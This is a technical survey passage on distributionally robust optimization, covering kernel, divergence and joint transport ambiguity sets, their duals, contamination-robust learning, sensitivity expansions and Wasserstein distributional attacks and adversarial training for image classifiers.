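The main test was a newsvendor problem, run 100 times with 20 observations each. Up to 20% of the training data came from a different distribution, while the test data were clean. With contaminated data, the new sets gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of the cost than the plain MMD ball or Bayesian sets based on Kullback-Leibler divergence. Without contamination, the Kullback-Leibler sets did better. When demand had two peaks but the model allowed only one, the plain MMD ball had a slightly lower mean cost in one dimension,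 and both a lower mean and a lower variance in five dimensions.

The portfolio test had five assets, three of them contaminated. At 10% contamination, the plain ball did clearly worse than the ball with the robust centre for radii below 0.2 and about as well for larger ones, so the robust centre mainly helps when the ball is small. It is also slower. Solving the newsvendor problem took roughly 260 to 310 seconds with the robust centre, against 2 to 6 seconds with the plain ball, and sampling the centre took at least another 15 seconds.

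These problems fall outside the compact setting of the original theorem. Gaussian demand is unbounded and the newsvendor's cost grows linearly with it, so with a bounded kernel, which Dellaporta and colleagues assume for their radius guarantee, the exact worst-case cost is infinite at every positive radius. The computed values are finite because the program checks the constraint at only 200 points, so they depend on the range those points cover.

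### Metrics targeted at the loss

Kernel sets compare distributions on test functions that have nothing to do with the task. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, use the losses of the allowed models as test functions. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta',Z)]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell(\theta',\hat Z)]\le r\qquad\text{for every allowed }\theta',$$

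together with a limit on the average of $\|Z\|^2$. Only increases count, since an adversary gains nothing by lowering the loss.

The loss $|\theta_1-z_1|+\varrho|\theta_2-z_2|$, with $\varrho$ large, illustrates the difference between kernel and transport distances. Changing how $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on each other, while keeping the distribution of each, can be a large move in Wasserstein distance but leaves the expected loss unchanged for every $\theta$. A small shift in $z_2$ is also small in Wasserstein distance, but the loss magnifies it by a factor of $\varrho$.

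The definition also limits what the set can protect against. For every allowed model, the worst-case loss is at most the average training loss plus $r$, so the robust model's training loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most $r$. The set excludes any shift that raises the loss of at least one allowed model by more than $r$, even if nobody would choose that model. It therefore suits a learner who worries about sampling error, heavy tails or corrupted data, the cases Fang and colleagues analyse, better than one who expects deployment data to differ from the training data.

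The exact dual is again a search for a function that lies above the loss. Here that function is the sum of a constant, a multiple of $\|z\|^2$ and a nonnegative mixture of the losses of other models. Because the mixture ranges over a continuum of models, Fang and colleagues draw $M$ models at random and impose the limit only for those. Dropping constraints enlarges the ambiguity set, so the sampled problem overestimates the exact worst case. In Zhu and colleagues' method, sampling leads to an underestimate instead, because it restricts where the adversary can move probability mass. In a small test with a known optimum, the error fell to about 1% at the largest $M$ for each of the three problem dimensions tried.

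The sampled problem still has a constraint at every point in the data space. Fang and colleagues handle these constraints by assuming that the loss is a maximum of finitely many functions that are affine in the data, with coefficients affine in the parameters. Each constraint then splits into one for each affine piece. Because the surrogate is convex, an affine piece minus the surrogate is concave in the data, so maximizing this difference over a convex data space is tractable. The result is a finite convex program, which is a second-order cone program when the data space and the set of allowed parameters have suitable descriptions.

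Absolute error, hinge loss with fixed labels and newsvendor costs all qualify. Two-stage linear problems, in which some decisions are made after the data are known, qualify in principle but can have very many pieces, so Fang and colleagues use a further approximation for them. The program does not cover truncated losses, squared error or neural networks.

On a compact data space, the kernel dual is exact for any model whose loss is upper semicontinuous in the data, including neural networks and classifiers under 0-1 loss. A surrogate verified at every point gives an upper bound. If the surrogate is checked only at chosen points, it gives a lower bound when the finite program is solved exactly, which is possible for losses convex in the parameters. For neural networks, checking only chosen points gives a heuristic. The Hilbert-norm penalty gives an upper bound for losses in the kernel's space,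 such as squared error in Gaussian kernel regression with a target from that space. The Bayesian kernel sets are heuristic for unbounded costs. The targeted sets give an upper bound on their own worst-case loss for linear models with piecewise affine losses, and this bound approaches the exact value as the number of sampled models grows.

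## Adversaries that reweight data as well as move it

Staib and Jegelka simplified the kernel problem by letting the adversary change only the weights of the training points. Divergence-based ambiguity sets impose this restriction by definition. The restriction makes the worst-case loss easy to compute for any model, but the loss does not account for data missing from the sample. Newer ambiguity sets therefore let the adversary both reweight and move the data.

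### Worst-case weights

Suppose the adversary multiplies the weight of each training point $\hat z_i$ by a factor $w_i\ge0$. The factors must average 1 so that the probabilities still add up to 1. A φ-divergence (also called an f-divergence) measures the size of the change as $\frac1N\sum_i\phi(w_i)$, where $\phi$ is convex and nonnegative and $\phi(1)=0$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$, and the $\chi^2$-divergence uses $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$. The adversary maximises the weighted loss $\frac1N\sum_iw_i\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)$ while keeping the divergence within a radius $\rho$.

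To derive the dual, let $\lambda$ be the price per unit of divergence, and let $\mu$ be a second multiplier for the condition that the factors average 1. The adversary can then choose each factor separately to maximise $w(\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)-\mu)-\lambda\phi(w)$. With $\phi^*$ as the conjugate of $\phi$, the worst-case loss is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \mu\in\mathbb R}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\mu+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)-\mu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

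*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) uses this dual for general reference distributions and notes that an optimal $\lambda$ and $\mu$ exist.

The formula contains no supremum over $z$ and depends on the loss only through its $N$ values at the training points. The shape of the loss between those points therefore does not matter, and a deep network is no harder to handle than a linear model. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies duals of this kind to the training of language models.

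For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Ne^{\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\},$$

and the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)/\lambda}$. With three training losses of 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda=1$, the point with the highest loss gets 67% of the weight.

For the $\chi^2$-divergence, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the training losses, as long as no factor has to fall below zero. With the same three losses and $\rho=0.06$, the factors are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and the average rises from 2 to 2.2.

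### What reweighting cannot reach

In the threshold example, all the data lie at 0, where the loss is 0. Reweighting the sample therefore leaves the expected loss at 0 for any radius, whereas the transport adversary raises it to 0.25. Yang and colleagues note that if a collection of face images contains no one from a minority group, reweighting it cannot protect that group.

Some divergences let the adversary add unseen points. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) shows that this depends on the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows, which is the penalty per unit of probability placed outside the sample. The limit is infinite for the Kullback-Leibler and $\chi^2$-divergences, so the adversary cannot add unseen points under either. For total variation, with $\phi(t)=|t-1|$, the limit is 1. At $\rho=0.25$, the adversary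 in the threshold example can therefore place 12.5% of the probability beyond the threshold. Removing this probability from the point 0 uses half of the radius, and adding it elsewhere uses the other half.

The distance to the threshold has no effect on this calculation. The adversary always puts the new probability where the loss is highest, however far that is from the sample. Computing the worst case then requires finding a global maximum of the loss over the data space, so the loss's shape as a function of the data matters again.

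### Training with worst-case weights

If the loss is convex in the parameters, the dual is jointly convex in $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$. For a fixed $\chi^2$ penalty, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a method that gets within $\delta$ of the optimum after about $1/\delta^2$ gradient evaluations if the loss is smooth in the parameters, and about $1/\delta^3$ otherwise. Neither count depends on the size of the training set.

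For neural networks, the guarantees only cover reaching a point with a small gradient. Standard proofs assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate, which may not hold here because each loss gradient is multiplied by a weight that changes with the loss. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) shows that the rate of change is at most a constant plus a multiple of the gradient's norm if $\phi^*$ has a Lipschitz derivative. Gradient descent with momentum and normalised steps then reaches a gradient norm of $\delta$ after about $1/\delta^4$ gradient evaluations.

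These rates are for a fixed penalty. With a fixed radius, the method must also optimise $\lambda$, and the dual can become very steep as $\lambda$ approaches 0. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) therefore keeps $\lambda$ above a chosen floor, which only approximates the original problem. The dual stays convex in $\lambda$ and $\mu$ even when the loss is nonconvex in $\theta$, but in the $\chi^2$ case the bound on the dual's curvature scales with the inverse cube of the floor.

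*Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses* (2023) also covers losses with kinks, as long as adding a quadratic in the parameters makes them convex. Its adversary chooses from a different set of reweightings. The worst case over this set is the mean loss plus a multiple of the average excess above the mean. About $1/\delta^3$ samples suffice, but this bound is for the gradient of a smoothed objective, so its exponent is not directly comparable with the others.

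Recent work also requires the algorithm to be differentially private, meaning that replacing one training record barely changes the probability of any output. Reweighting makes this harder, because a record with a high loss gains influence. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty and losses between 0 and $U$, one record can receive $e^{U/\lambda}$ times the weight of another.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, propose two private methods for a fixed penalty, one for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and one for a broader class of divergences. Both limit the size of the gradients and add Gaussian noise. To reduce the noise needed, most steps estimate only the change in the gradient since the previous step. For a model with $n$ parameters and a privacy parameter $\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}$ (smaller means more private),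 the expected gradient norm is at most of order

$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt n}{N\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}}\Big)^{2/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Ten times as much data shrinks this bound by a factor of about 4.6. Xu and colleagues report that it matches the best known rate for private nonconvex training without an adversary. The loss may be nonconvex in the parameters, but it must be bounded and have bounded first and second derivatives in them. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so a network trained with it does not satisfy the theorem unless the loss is modified. In tests on image data, including deliberately imbalanced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the methods did better than earlier private algorithms for min-max problems.

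### Points that carry weights

Blanchet and colleagues treat reweighting as a form of transport. Each training point starts as a pair $(\hat z_i,1)$ of a location and a weight, and the adversary moves it to a new pair $(Z,W)$ with $W\ge0$. The new pair contributes $W\ell(\theta,Z)$ to the expected loss. The resulting distribution gives a set $A$ the probability $\mathbb E[W\,\mathbb 1\{Z\in A\}]$, so its total probability is 1 exactly when $\mathbb E[W]=1$.

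A conditional moment constraint is a stronger version of this requirement. It fixes the average weight separately for each value of some known quantity, such as the starting point. Different costs and constraints give the familiar ambiguity sets:

| Ambiguity set | Cost of changing $(\hat z,1)$ to $(z,w)$ | Constraint on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | $c(z,\hat z)$ if $w=1$, otherwise infinite | average 1 overall |
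| Divergence | $\phi(w)$ if $z=\hat z$, otherwise infinite | average 1 overall |
| Sinkhorn | $\alpha\phi(w)$ if $z$ stays where the blurring put it, otherwise infinite | average 1 for each training point |
| Joint | $a_1w\,c(z,\hat z)+a_2\phi(w)$ | average 1 overall |

In the transport row, every weight stays at 1, so the constraint holds automatically and the average of $c(Z,\hat Z)$ is the usual transport cost.

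In the divergence row, the locations stay fixed. The adversary could give a training point a random weight, but replacing that weight with its mean leaves the expected loss unchanged and cannot raise the average of the convex function $\phi$. So one factor $w_i$ per point is enough, and this gives the divergence ball. For divergences that allow unseen points, Blanchet and colleagues add a point to the reference distribution at the location of highest loss, with a starting weight of zero.

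In the Sinkhorn row, the reference distribution consists of blurred copies of the training points, and $\phi$ is the Kullback-Leibler function. This row needs the conditional constraint, under which the adversary may reweight locations within each copy but must keep the copy's total probability at $1/N$. In the divergence row, the same constraint would force each point to keep its original weight, so the adversary could not reweight the data.

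### The joint dual and its tractable cases

The joint cost multiplies the transport cost by the weight $w$, so the cost of moving a point increases with its weight. The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ satisfy $1/a_1+1/a_2=1$. Setting $a_1=\infty$ rules out movement and leaves the pure divergence set, and setting $a_2=\infty$ leaves the pure transport set.

For given multipliers, the adversary chooses $z$ and $w$ for each training point to maximise

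$$w\,\big\{\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda a_1c(z,\hat z_i)-\mu\big\}-\lambda a_2\phi(w).$$

Because $w$ is nonnegative, the best location is the same for every positive weight. It is the one that attains the c-transform at price $\lambda a_1$. Writing $\ell^c_i$ for this c-transform and maximising over $w$ gives the dual

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \mu\in\mathbb R}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\mu+\frac{\lambda a_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell^c_i-\mu}{\lambda a_2}\Big)\Big\},$$

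where $\rho$ now limits the total cost of moving and reweighting. This is the divergence dual with each training loss replaced by its c-transform. Blanchet and colleagues assume that $\phi^*$ is strictly increasing, which excludes the $\chi^2$-divergence, but this step only needs the weights to be nonnegative.

The extra search over weights is easy, so the joint problem is tractable whenever the c-transforms are. Blanchet and colleagues give two finite convex programs for the Kullback-Leibler case. One extends the program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn under the same assumptions, with a $p$-norm as the cost. The other covers losses that are maxima of linear pieces $a_k^\top z+b_k$, with squared Euclidean distance as the cost and the whole space as the support. The c-transform is then the maximum over $k$ of $a_k^\top\hat z_i+b_k+\|a_k\|_2^2/(4\lambda a_1)$.

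For linear predictors with other losses, the one-dimensional search described earlier supplies the c-transforms.

In 2023 Blanchet and colleagues illustrated the result with a support vector machine trained on 32 points in the plane. The worst-case distribution moved more points across the decision boundary as the radius grew, and it gave the most weight to the points farthest on the wrong side.

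### Duality without compactness

A conditional moment constraint makes duality harder to prove. It imposes one condition for each value of the known quantity, so there may be infinitely many conditions if the reference distribution is continuous. The single multiplier $\mu$ becomes a function $\psi$ of the starting point. The proof by Blanchet and colleagues assumes that the locations and weights lie in a compact set, which excludes unbounded data. They conjectured that duality can fail without this assumption.

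Chen and Roth (2026), in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*, confirm this with an example. The locations $v\ge1$ cannot move, changing a weight from 1 to $w$ costs $(w-1)^2$, and the weights must average 1 at every location. The objective is the average of $v(w-1)$, which is therefore always 0. But for a price $\lambda$ and a bounded multiplier $\psi$, the dual adversary can gain up to

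$$\frac{(v-\psi(v))^2}{4\lambda}$$

at each location with $v>\psi(v)$. If $v$ has a finite mean but an infinite second moment, the average gain is infinite, so the dual value is infinite. The unbounded multiplier $\psi(v)=v$ would close the gap, but the dual does not allow it.

Chen and Roth then show which conditions can replace compactness. Duality holds if slightly violating the constraints cannot give the adversary a gain that persists as the violation shrinks to zero. Their proof takes a plan that slightly violates the constraints and repairs it in two steps:

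1. If the plan costs too much, mix in a small share of a plan that satisfies the weight constraints and costs less than $\rho$.
2. Wherever the average weight is too high, mix in a plan whose average weight is too low, and vice versa. For example, if the average weight at some starting point is 1.02 and the second plan's is 0.5, a share of 3.8% brings the average back to 1.

The shares needed for the repair shrink as the violations shrink. The repaired plan could still lose much of the objective if a few starting points contributed most of it. The proof therefore assumes that, among nearly feasible plans, any vanishing fraction of the starting points contributes a vanishing share of the positive loss. The example with the gap violates this assumption. The assumption holds if the objective grows more slowly than any positive multiple of the transport cost, for example when the objective grows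 like $\|u\|^q$ and the cost like $\|u-\hat u\|^p$ with $q<p$, where $u=(z,w)$.

The theorem allows unbounded data and losses, and requires only that the losses and costs be measurable. It does not guarantee that a worst-case distribution or an optimal multiplier exists. Under additional conditions, two further results allow the multipliers to be continuous and the supremum to move inside the expectation. For a finite sample, duality requires only the reference plans for the repairs and a finite worst-case value, so the new proof matters most for continuous reference distributions.

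The framework of Chen and Roth also allows average weights other than 1. Suppose half of a hospital's training patients are over 60, but three quarters of its future patients will be. The weights must then average 1.5 for the older patients and 0.5 for the younger ones, and the adversary can still reweight patients within each group.

### OT-regularised divergences

A closely related definition treats reweighting and transport as two successive stages. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, define the OT-regularised divergence as

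$$D^c_\phi(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\inf_{R}\ \big\{D_\phi(R\,\|\,\hat P)+d_c(Q,R)\big\}.$$

The adversary first reweights the reference distribution $\hat P$ into an intermediate distribution $R$, then transports $R$ to $Q$. Setting $a_1=a_2=1$ in the joint dual gives the dual of this problem. It holds for any measurable loss that is bounded below, including that of a neural network, and for any lower semicontinuous cost that is zero when nothing moves.

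Suppose half of the data in the threshold example lie at 0 and half at 1, so the average loss is 0.5. With a budget of 0.25, transport alone raises the average loss to 0.75, and Kullback-Leibler reweighting alone raises it to about 0.84. An adversary that can do both raises it to 0.87. It uses about 0.11 of the budget to raise the weight at 1 from 50% to 73%, and the remaining 0.14 to move probability from 0 to 1.

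This worst case moves only part of the probability at 0. Blanchet and colleagues' formula for the worst-case distribution assigns each training point a single destination and a single weight. It fails here because staying at 0 and moving to 1 are equally good at the optimal multiplier.

In neural network training, the adversary first looks for a damaging version of each input, then reweights the data so that the learner concentrates on the inputs with the highest losses. Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which adding reweighting improved robustness. They also prove sample-size bounds for classifiers.

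### When the training data are contaminated

Reweighting towards high losses is harmful if the high losses come from bad data. Suppose nine training points have a loss of 1 and a corrupted tenth has a loss of 11. A $\chi^2$ adversary with radius 1 raises the corrupted point's weight from 10% to 40%, so the learner prioritizes fitting a point it should ignore.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) separates the corruption of the training data from the later distribution shift. An adversary inspects a clean sample and replaces a fraction $\eta$ of its points with arbitrary ones. The learner sees only the corrupted sample, but must find a model that performs well on every distribution in a Wasserstein-1 ball around the clean distribution.

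An earlier approach uses a single ambiguity set, enlarged to let the adversary discard a fraction $\eta$ of the probability before measuring the Wasserstein distance. Li and colleagues show that, as the allowed shift shrinks to zero, the adversary keeps the fraction $1-\eta$ of the data with the highest losses. The adversary thus keeps the outliers, which it should discard, and discards the points that the model fits best.

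Their own method requires the loss to be convex and Lipschitz in a linear score $\theta^\top x$. With fixed labels and a norm cost, the Lipschitz penalty is exact for the standard losses they consider. The method must then minimise the average clean loss plus this penalty without knowing which points are clean.

To do so, they write each loss as a maximum over lines with slopes $\alpha_i$, as in the proof of Toland's formula:

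$$\ell_{y_i}(\theta^\top x_i)=\max_{\alpha_i}\ \big\{\alpha_i\,\theta^\top x_i-\ell^*_{y_i}(\alpha_i)\big\}.$$

The inputs now affect the update of $\theta$ only through the average of the vectors $\alpha_ix_i$. A few extreme inputs can distort an ordinary average, but efficient estimators from robust statistics limit this distortion. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the average robustly, updates $\theta$, and updates the slopes. It computes the slopes directly from the corrupted data, because a corrupted point affects only its own slope.

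If the clean inputs have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the score, the algorithm brings the robust objective within order $\sigma L\|\theta^*\|_2\sqrt\eta$ of its minimum with high probability, where $\theta^*$ is the optimal model. This takes about $d/\eta$ samples for inputs of dimension $d$, up to logarithmic factors. The error bound does not grow with the dimension, but it doubles when the contamination $\eta$ quadruples, and more data do not remove it. The algorithm also needs $\eta$, $\sigma$ and the distance from its starting point to the optimum, which a user would have to estimate.

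The method covers linear models with absolute, Huber, hinge or logistic loss. It excludes squared error, whose worst-case loss over a Wasserstein-1 ball is infinite. It also excludes truncated losses, which are not convex in the score, and neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters.

For Kullback-Leibler and $\chi^2$ sets around a finite sample, the dual gives the exact worst-case loss of any fixed model with finite training losses, including deep networks and decision trees. Training can approach the optimum when the loss is convex in the parameters, but for smooth neural networks it is guaranteed only to find approximate stationary points. Joint sets also have an exact dual for finite samples. The finite programs compute it exactly for fixed models with piecewise concave losses under the stated cost conditions. For other models, an upper bound on every c-transform gives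 an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while gradient attacks on neural networks give only a heuristic estimate. With contaminated data, the result for linear models with convex Lipschitz losses is an approximation with a proven error bound.

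## First-order estimates and distributional attacks on deep networks

For neural networks, the hard part is finding the worst place to move each input, whether or not the adversary can also reweight the data. When the budget is small, the worst moves are short, and the gradient of the loss at the data approximately determines them. This gives a fast way to construct attacks and, for smooth networks, to estimate the worst-case loss, although neither the attacks nor the estimate has guarantees at the budgets common in practice.

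### Pointwise and distributional attacks

Most research on adversarial images studies pointwise attacks, which move each image by at most some radius $r$. The Wasserstein-$p$ ball of radius $r$ limits only the average movement, so it includes every such attack, and the worst-case loss under distributional attacks is at least as high.

In the threshold example, a pointwise attack of radius 0.5 leaves the loss at 0, but a distributional attack with the same mean squared movement (0.25) raises the loss to 0.25.

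Cranko and colleagues study an adversary that lies between these two. It assigns a radius $g(\hat z)$ to each starting point, with an average of at most $\varepsilon$, and then moves each point to the worst place within its radius. When the transport cost is a norm, their Theorem 2 states that

$$\sup_{g}\ \mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\sup_{\|z-\hat Z\|\le g(\hat Z)}\ell(\theta,z)\Big]\ \le\ V(\varepsilon).$$

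The constant choice $g=\varepsilon$ is a pointwise attack, so the distributional worst case is an upper bound on the pointwise one for a loss of any shape. The two sides of the inequality are equal if the reference distribution has no atoms (single points with positive probability) and is concentrated on a compact set where the loss is continuous.

Atoms matter because this adversary must use the same radius for all the data at a point. Suppose the loss is $\min\{1,z^2\}$, all the data are at 0, the cost is distance, and the budget is 0.25. The adversary has to use a radius of 0.25 for all the data, which gives a loss of 0.0625. A distributional adversary can move a quarter of the data to 1, which gives an average loss of 0.25. If the data were instead spread over a tiny interval around 0, the first adversary could use a radius of about 1 for a quarter of the points and 0 for the rest, and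 its average loss would also be about 0.25.

Cranko and colleagues point out that a training sample satisfies the compactness condition, but it consists entirely of atoms, so their equality does not apply to it. However, some nearly optimal distributional attack splits at most one training point, so the gap between the two sides of the equality is at most $1/N$ for $N$ distinct points and a loss between 0 and 1.

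### The small-radius expansion

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, compute how fast the worst-case loss starts to rise. For a fixed model and $p>1$, let $q=p/(p-1)$ and

$$G=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The worst-case loss over a Wasserstein-$p$ ball of radius $r$ is then

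$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)+rG+o(r),$$

where $o(r)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $r$ as $r$ goes to 0. In terms of the budget $\varepsilon=r^p$, the rise is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/p}$.

The proof bounds the rise from above and below. For the upper bound, the change in loss from $\hat z$ to $z$ is the integral of the gradient along the line segment between them. By Hölder's inequality, the average change is at most $r$ times the $q$-norm of the gradients along these segments. As $r$ shrinks, the segments contract to the data points and the $q$-norm tends to $G$.

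For the lower bound, Bartl and colleagues construct an attack that achieves this rate. It moves each data point in its steepest direction by a distance of

$$r\,\big(\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)\|_*/G\big)^{q-1}.$$

The average $p$-th power of these distances is exactly $r^p$.

For example, suppose the loss has slope 1 at one data point and slope 7 at another. With $p=2$, $G$ is the root mean square of the slopes, which is 5. The distributional attack moves the first point by $0.2r$ and the second by $1.4r$, which raises the average loss by about $(0.2\times1+1.4\times7)r/2=5r$. A pointwise attack moves both points by $r$ and raises the average loss by about $4r$.

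The result extends to training. Among the models that minimise the ordinary loss, the one with the smallest $G$ has a worst-case loss that exceeds that of the best robust model by only $o(r)$. If the ordinary loss has an invertible matrix $H$ of second derivatives at its minimiser $\theta^*$, and further smoothness conditions hold, the robust minimiser is approximately $\theta^*-rH^{-1}\nabla_\theta G$. For linear regression, this formula describes how the lasso and ridge penalties shrink the coefficients. It usually does not apply to large networks, because they have many equally good parameter settings near any minimum, which makes $H$ singular.

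### The smoothness it needs

The theorem requires the gradient with respect to the data to exist, be continuous in the data and the parameters together, and grow no faster than the distance from the origin raised to the power $p-1$. It does not require convexity. No data may lie on the boundary of the support, which is a problem for images because a pure black pixel can only get lighter. If the steepest direction would make it darker, the formula overstates what the adversary can gain.

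Networks of rectified linear units violate the smoothness condition at their kinks. For the loss $\max\{0,z\}$ with all the data at 0, the worst-case loss is $r$, but the usual convention of setting the slope at the kink to 0 gives an estimate of 0. The expansion still holds if no data point lies on a kink, but it may become inaccurate once the moves carry a data point across one.

Even for a smooth loss, the theorem gives no radius up to which the estimate is accurate, because the estimate uses the gradient only at the data points. In the threshold example, the gradient is 0 at every data point, so the estimate is 0 at every radius, but the true value with squared distance is $r^2$ for $r$ up to 1. The estimate can also be too high. For the loss $1-\cos z$ with all the data at $\pi/2$, the estimate is $1+r$, which is accurate to within 0.0002 at $r=0.1$. At $r=2$ it is 3, although the loss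 never exceeds 2.

A second-order term can correct for curvature. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives the exact term, where Bartl and colleagues had only an upper bound. In one dimension with $p=2$, it is

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[\ell''(\ell')^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[(\ell')^2\big]},$$

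where the primes denote derivatives in $z$. Curvature therefore counts most where the loss is steep, and downward curvature lowers the estimate. For $1-\cos z$ with the data spread very tightly around $2\pi/3$ and $r=0.5$, the first-order estimate is 1.93, the second-order estimate is 1.87, and the true value is 1.85.

The conditions are much stricter than for the first-order term. Sauldubois assumes that the reference distribution has no atoms, that the slope stays away from zero, and that the loss satisfies a curvature condition, as strongly concave losses do. The empirical distribution of a training sample has atoms, and neural network losses generally violate the other two assumptions.

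### From the expansion to an attack

The proof of the expansion contains an attack, because it specifies how far to move each input. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) turns this attack into an algorithm that includes two standard pointwise attacks as special cases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that raises or lowers each pixel by $r$, depending on the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back to within $r$ of the original.

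Bai and colleagues' algorithm also takes repeated gradient steps, but the step length for each image is proportional to $(\|\nabla_z\ell\|_*/G)^{q-1}$. After each step, it projects the whole test set back into the Wasserstein ball, so the images share one budget. In the limit $p=\infty$, $q$ is 1 and all steps have the same length. If the norm is also the ∞-norm, a single step is FGSM and repeated steps are PGD. With $p=2$, images with steeper losses move farther.

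The choice of loss matters because the images share a budget. Cross-entropy is often steep for images that the network already misclassifies, so the attack wastes budget on them. Bai and colleagues therefore use the ReDLR loss, which is constant at 0 for misclassified images. For a correctly classified image with highest scores $s_1>s_2\ge s_3$, it equals $-(s_1-s_2)/(s_1-s_3)$. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give $-0.5$, and the loss rises to 0 as $s_2$ approaches $s_1$.

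In 2023 they attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to withstand pointwise attacks. At a radius of 8/255 in the ∞-norm, average accuracy was 57.66% under the pointwise attacks of AutoAttack and 45.46% under the distributional attack with $p=2$. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%. The strength of the distributional attack depended on the ReDLR loss. In the ∞-norm, accuracy was 61.32% when the attack used cross-entropy and 79.00% when it used the unrectified version of ReDLR, so with either loss it was weaker than the pointwise attack despite its looser limit.

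### Estimating robust accuracy without an attack

The same expansion gives a quick estimate of how much accuracy an attack can destroy. Suppose the average loss is $C$ on correctly classified images and $W$ on misclassified ones. If turning a correct image into an error raises its loss by about $W-C$, and the attack can raise the average loss by only about $rG$, then accuracy falls by at most about

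$$\frac{rG}{W-C}.$$

For example, with $C=0.1$, $W=2.1$ and $rG=0.2$, accuracy falls by at most about 10 percentage points. Computing this estimate and an upper estimate from a simple attack took at most 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, while AutoAttack took 3 to 40 minutes.

The weakness is the assumption that a newly misclassified image has a typical error loss. An image that has just crossed the decision boundary can have a cross-entropy of about 0.69, which in this example is an increase of 0.59 rather than 2. An attack that raises the average loss by 0.2 could then make the model misclassify about a third of the images.

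Bai and colleagues exclude this by assuming that, within the ball, the distributions of correctly classified and misclassified images each change by only $o(r)$. A continuous network that classifies any of the data correctly cannot literally satisfy this assumption, because its correctly classified images can be shifted slightly without changing any prediction, and this shift changes their distribution by an amount proportional to $r$. The estimate is therefore better understood as a heuristic than as a bound. For pointwise attacks of radius 8/255, the supposed lower bound exceeded the measured accuracy under attack for some networks, and Bai and colleagues warn against using it for large attacks.

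### Training against distributional attacks

The 2023 paper proposed training methods but did not test them. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and for an attacked one. It replaces the pointwise attack in TRADES with a distributional one. The attack uses ReDLR, but the network trains on cross-entropy because ReDLR is flat for misclassified images, so the network could not learn from them.

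A distributional attack on the full training set would be too slow to repeat after every update. Training therefore uses an estimate of $G$ from a random 10% of the training set and gives each batch a radius of $rG_B/G$, where $G_B$ is the value for that batch. Batches with steeper losses get a larger radius, and if the network stayed fixed, the attacks on all the batches together would stay within the overall radius $r$.

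Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five RobustBench networks for at most 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. Both kinds of attack had a radius of 8/255 in the ∞-norm. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the best configuration of each network.

| Original network | Extra data in original training | Clean | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
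| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | none | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and others, 2020 | external images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and others, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang and others, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

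Distributional accuracy improved for all five networks, but clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. The two networks trained only on the original images gained the most and also became more robust to pointwise attacks. The other three lost some pointwise robustness, probably because the fine-tuning used far less data than the original training.

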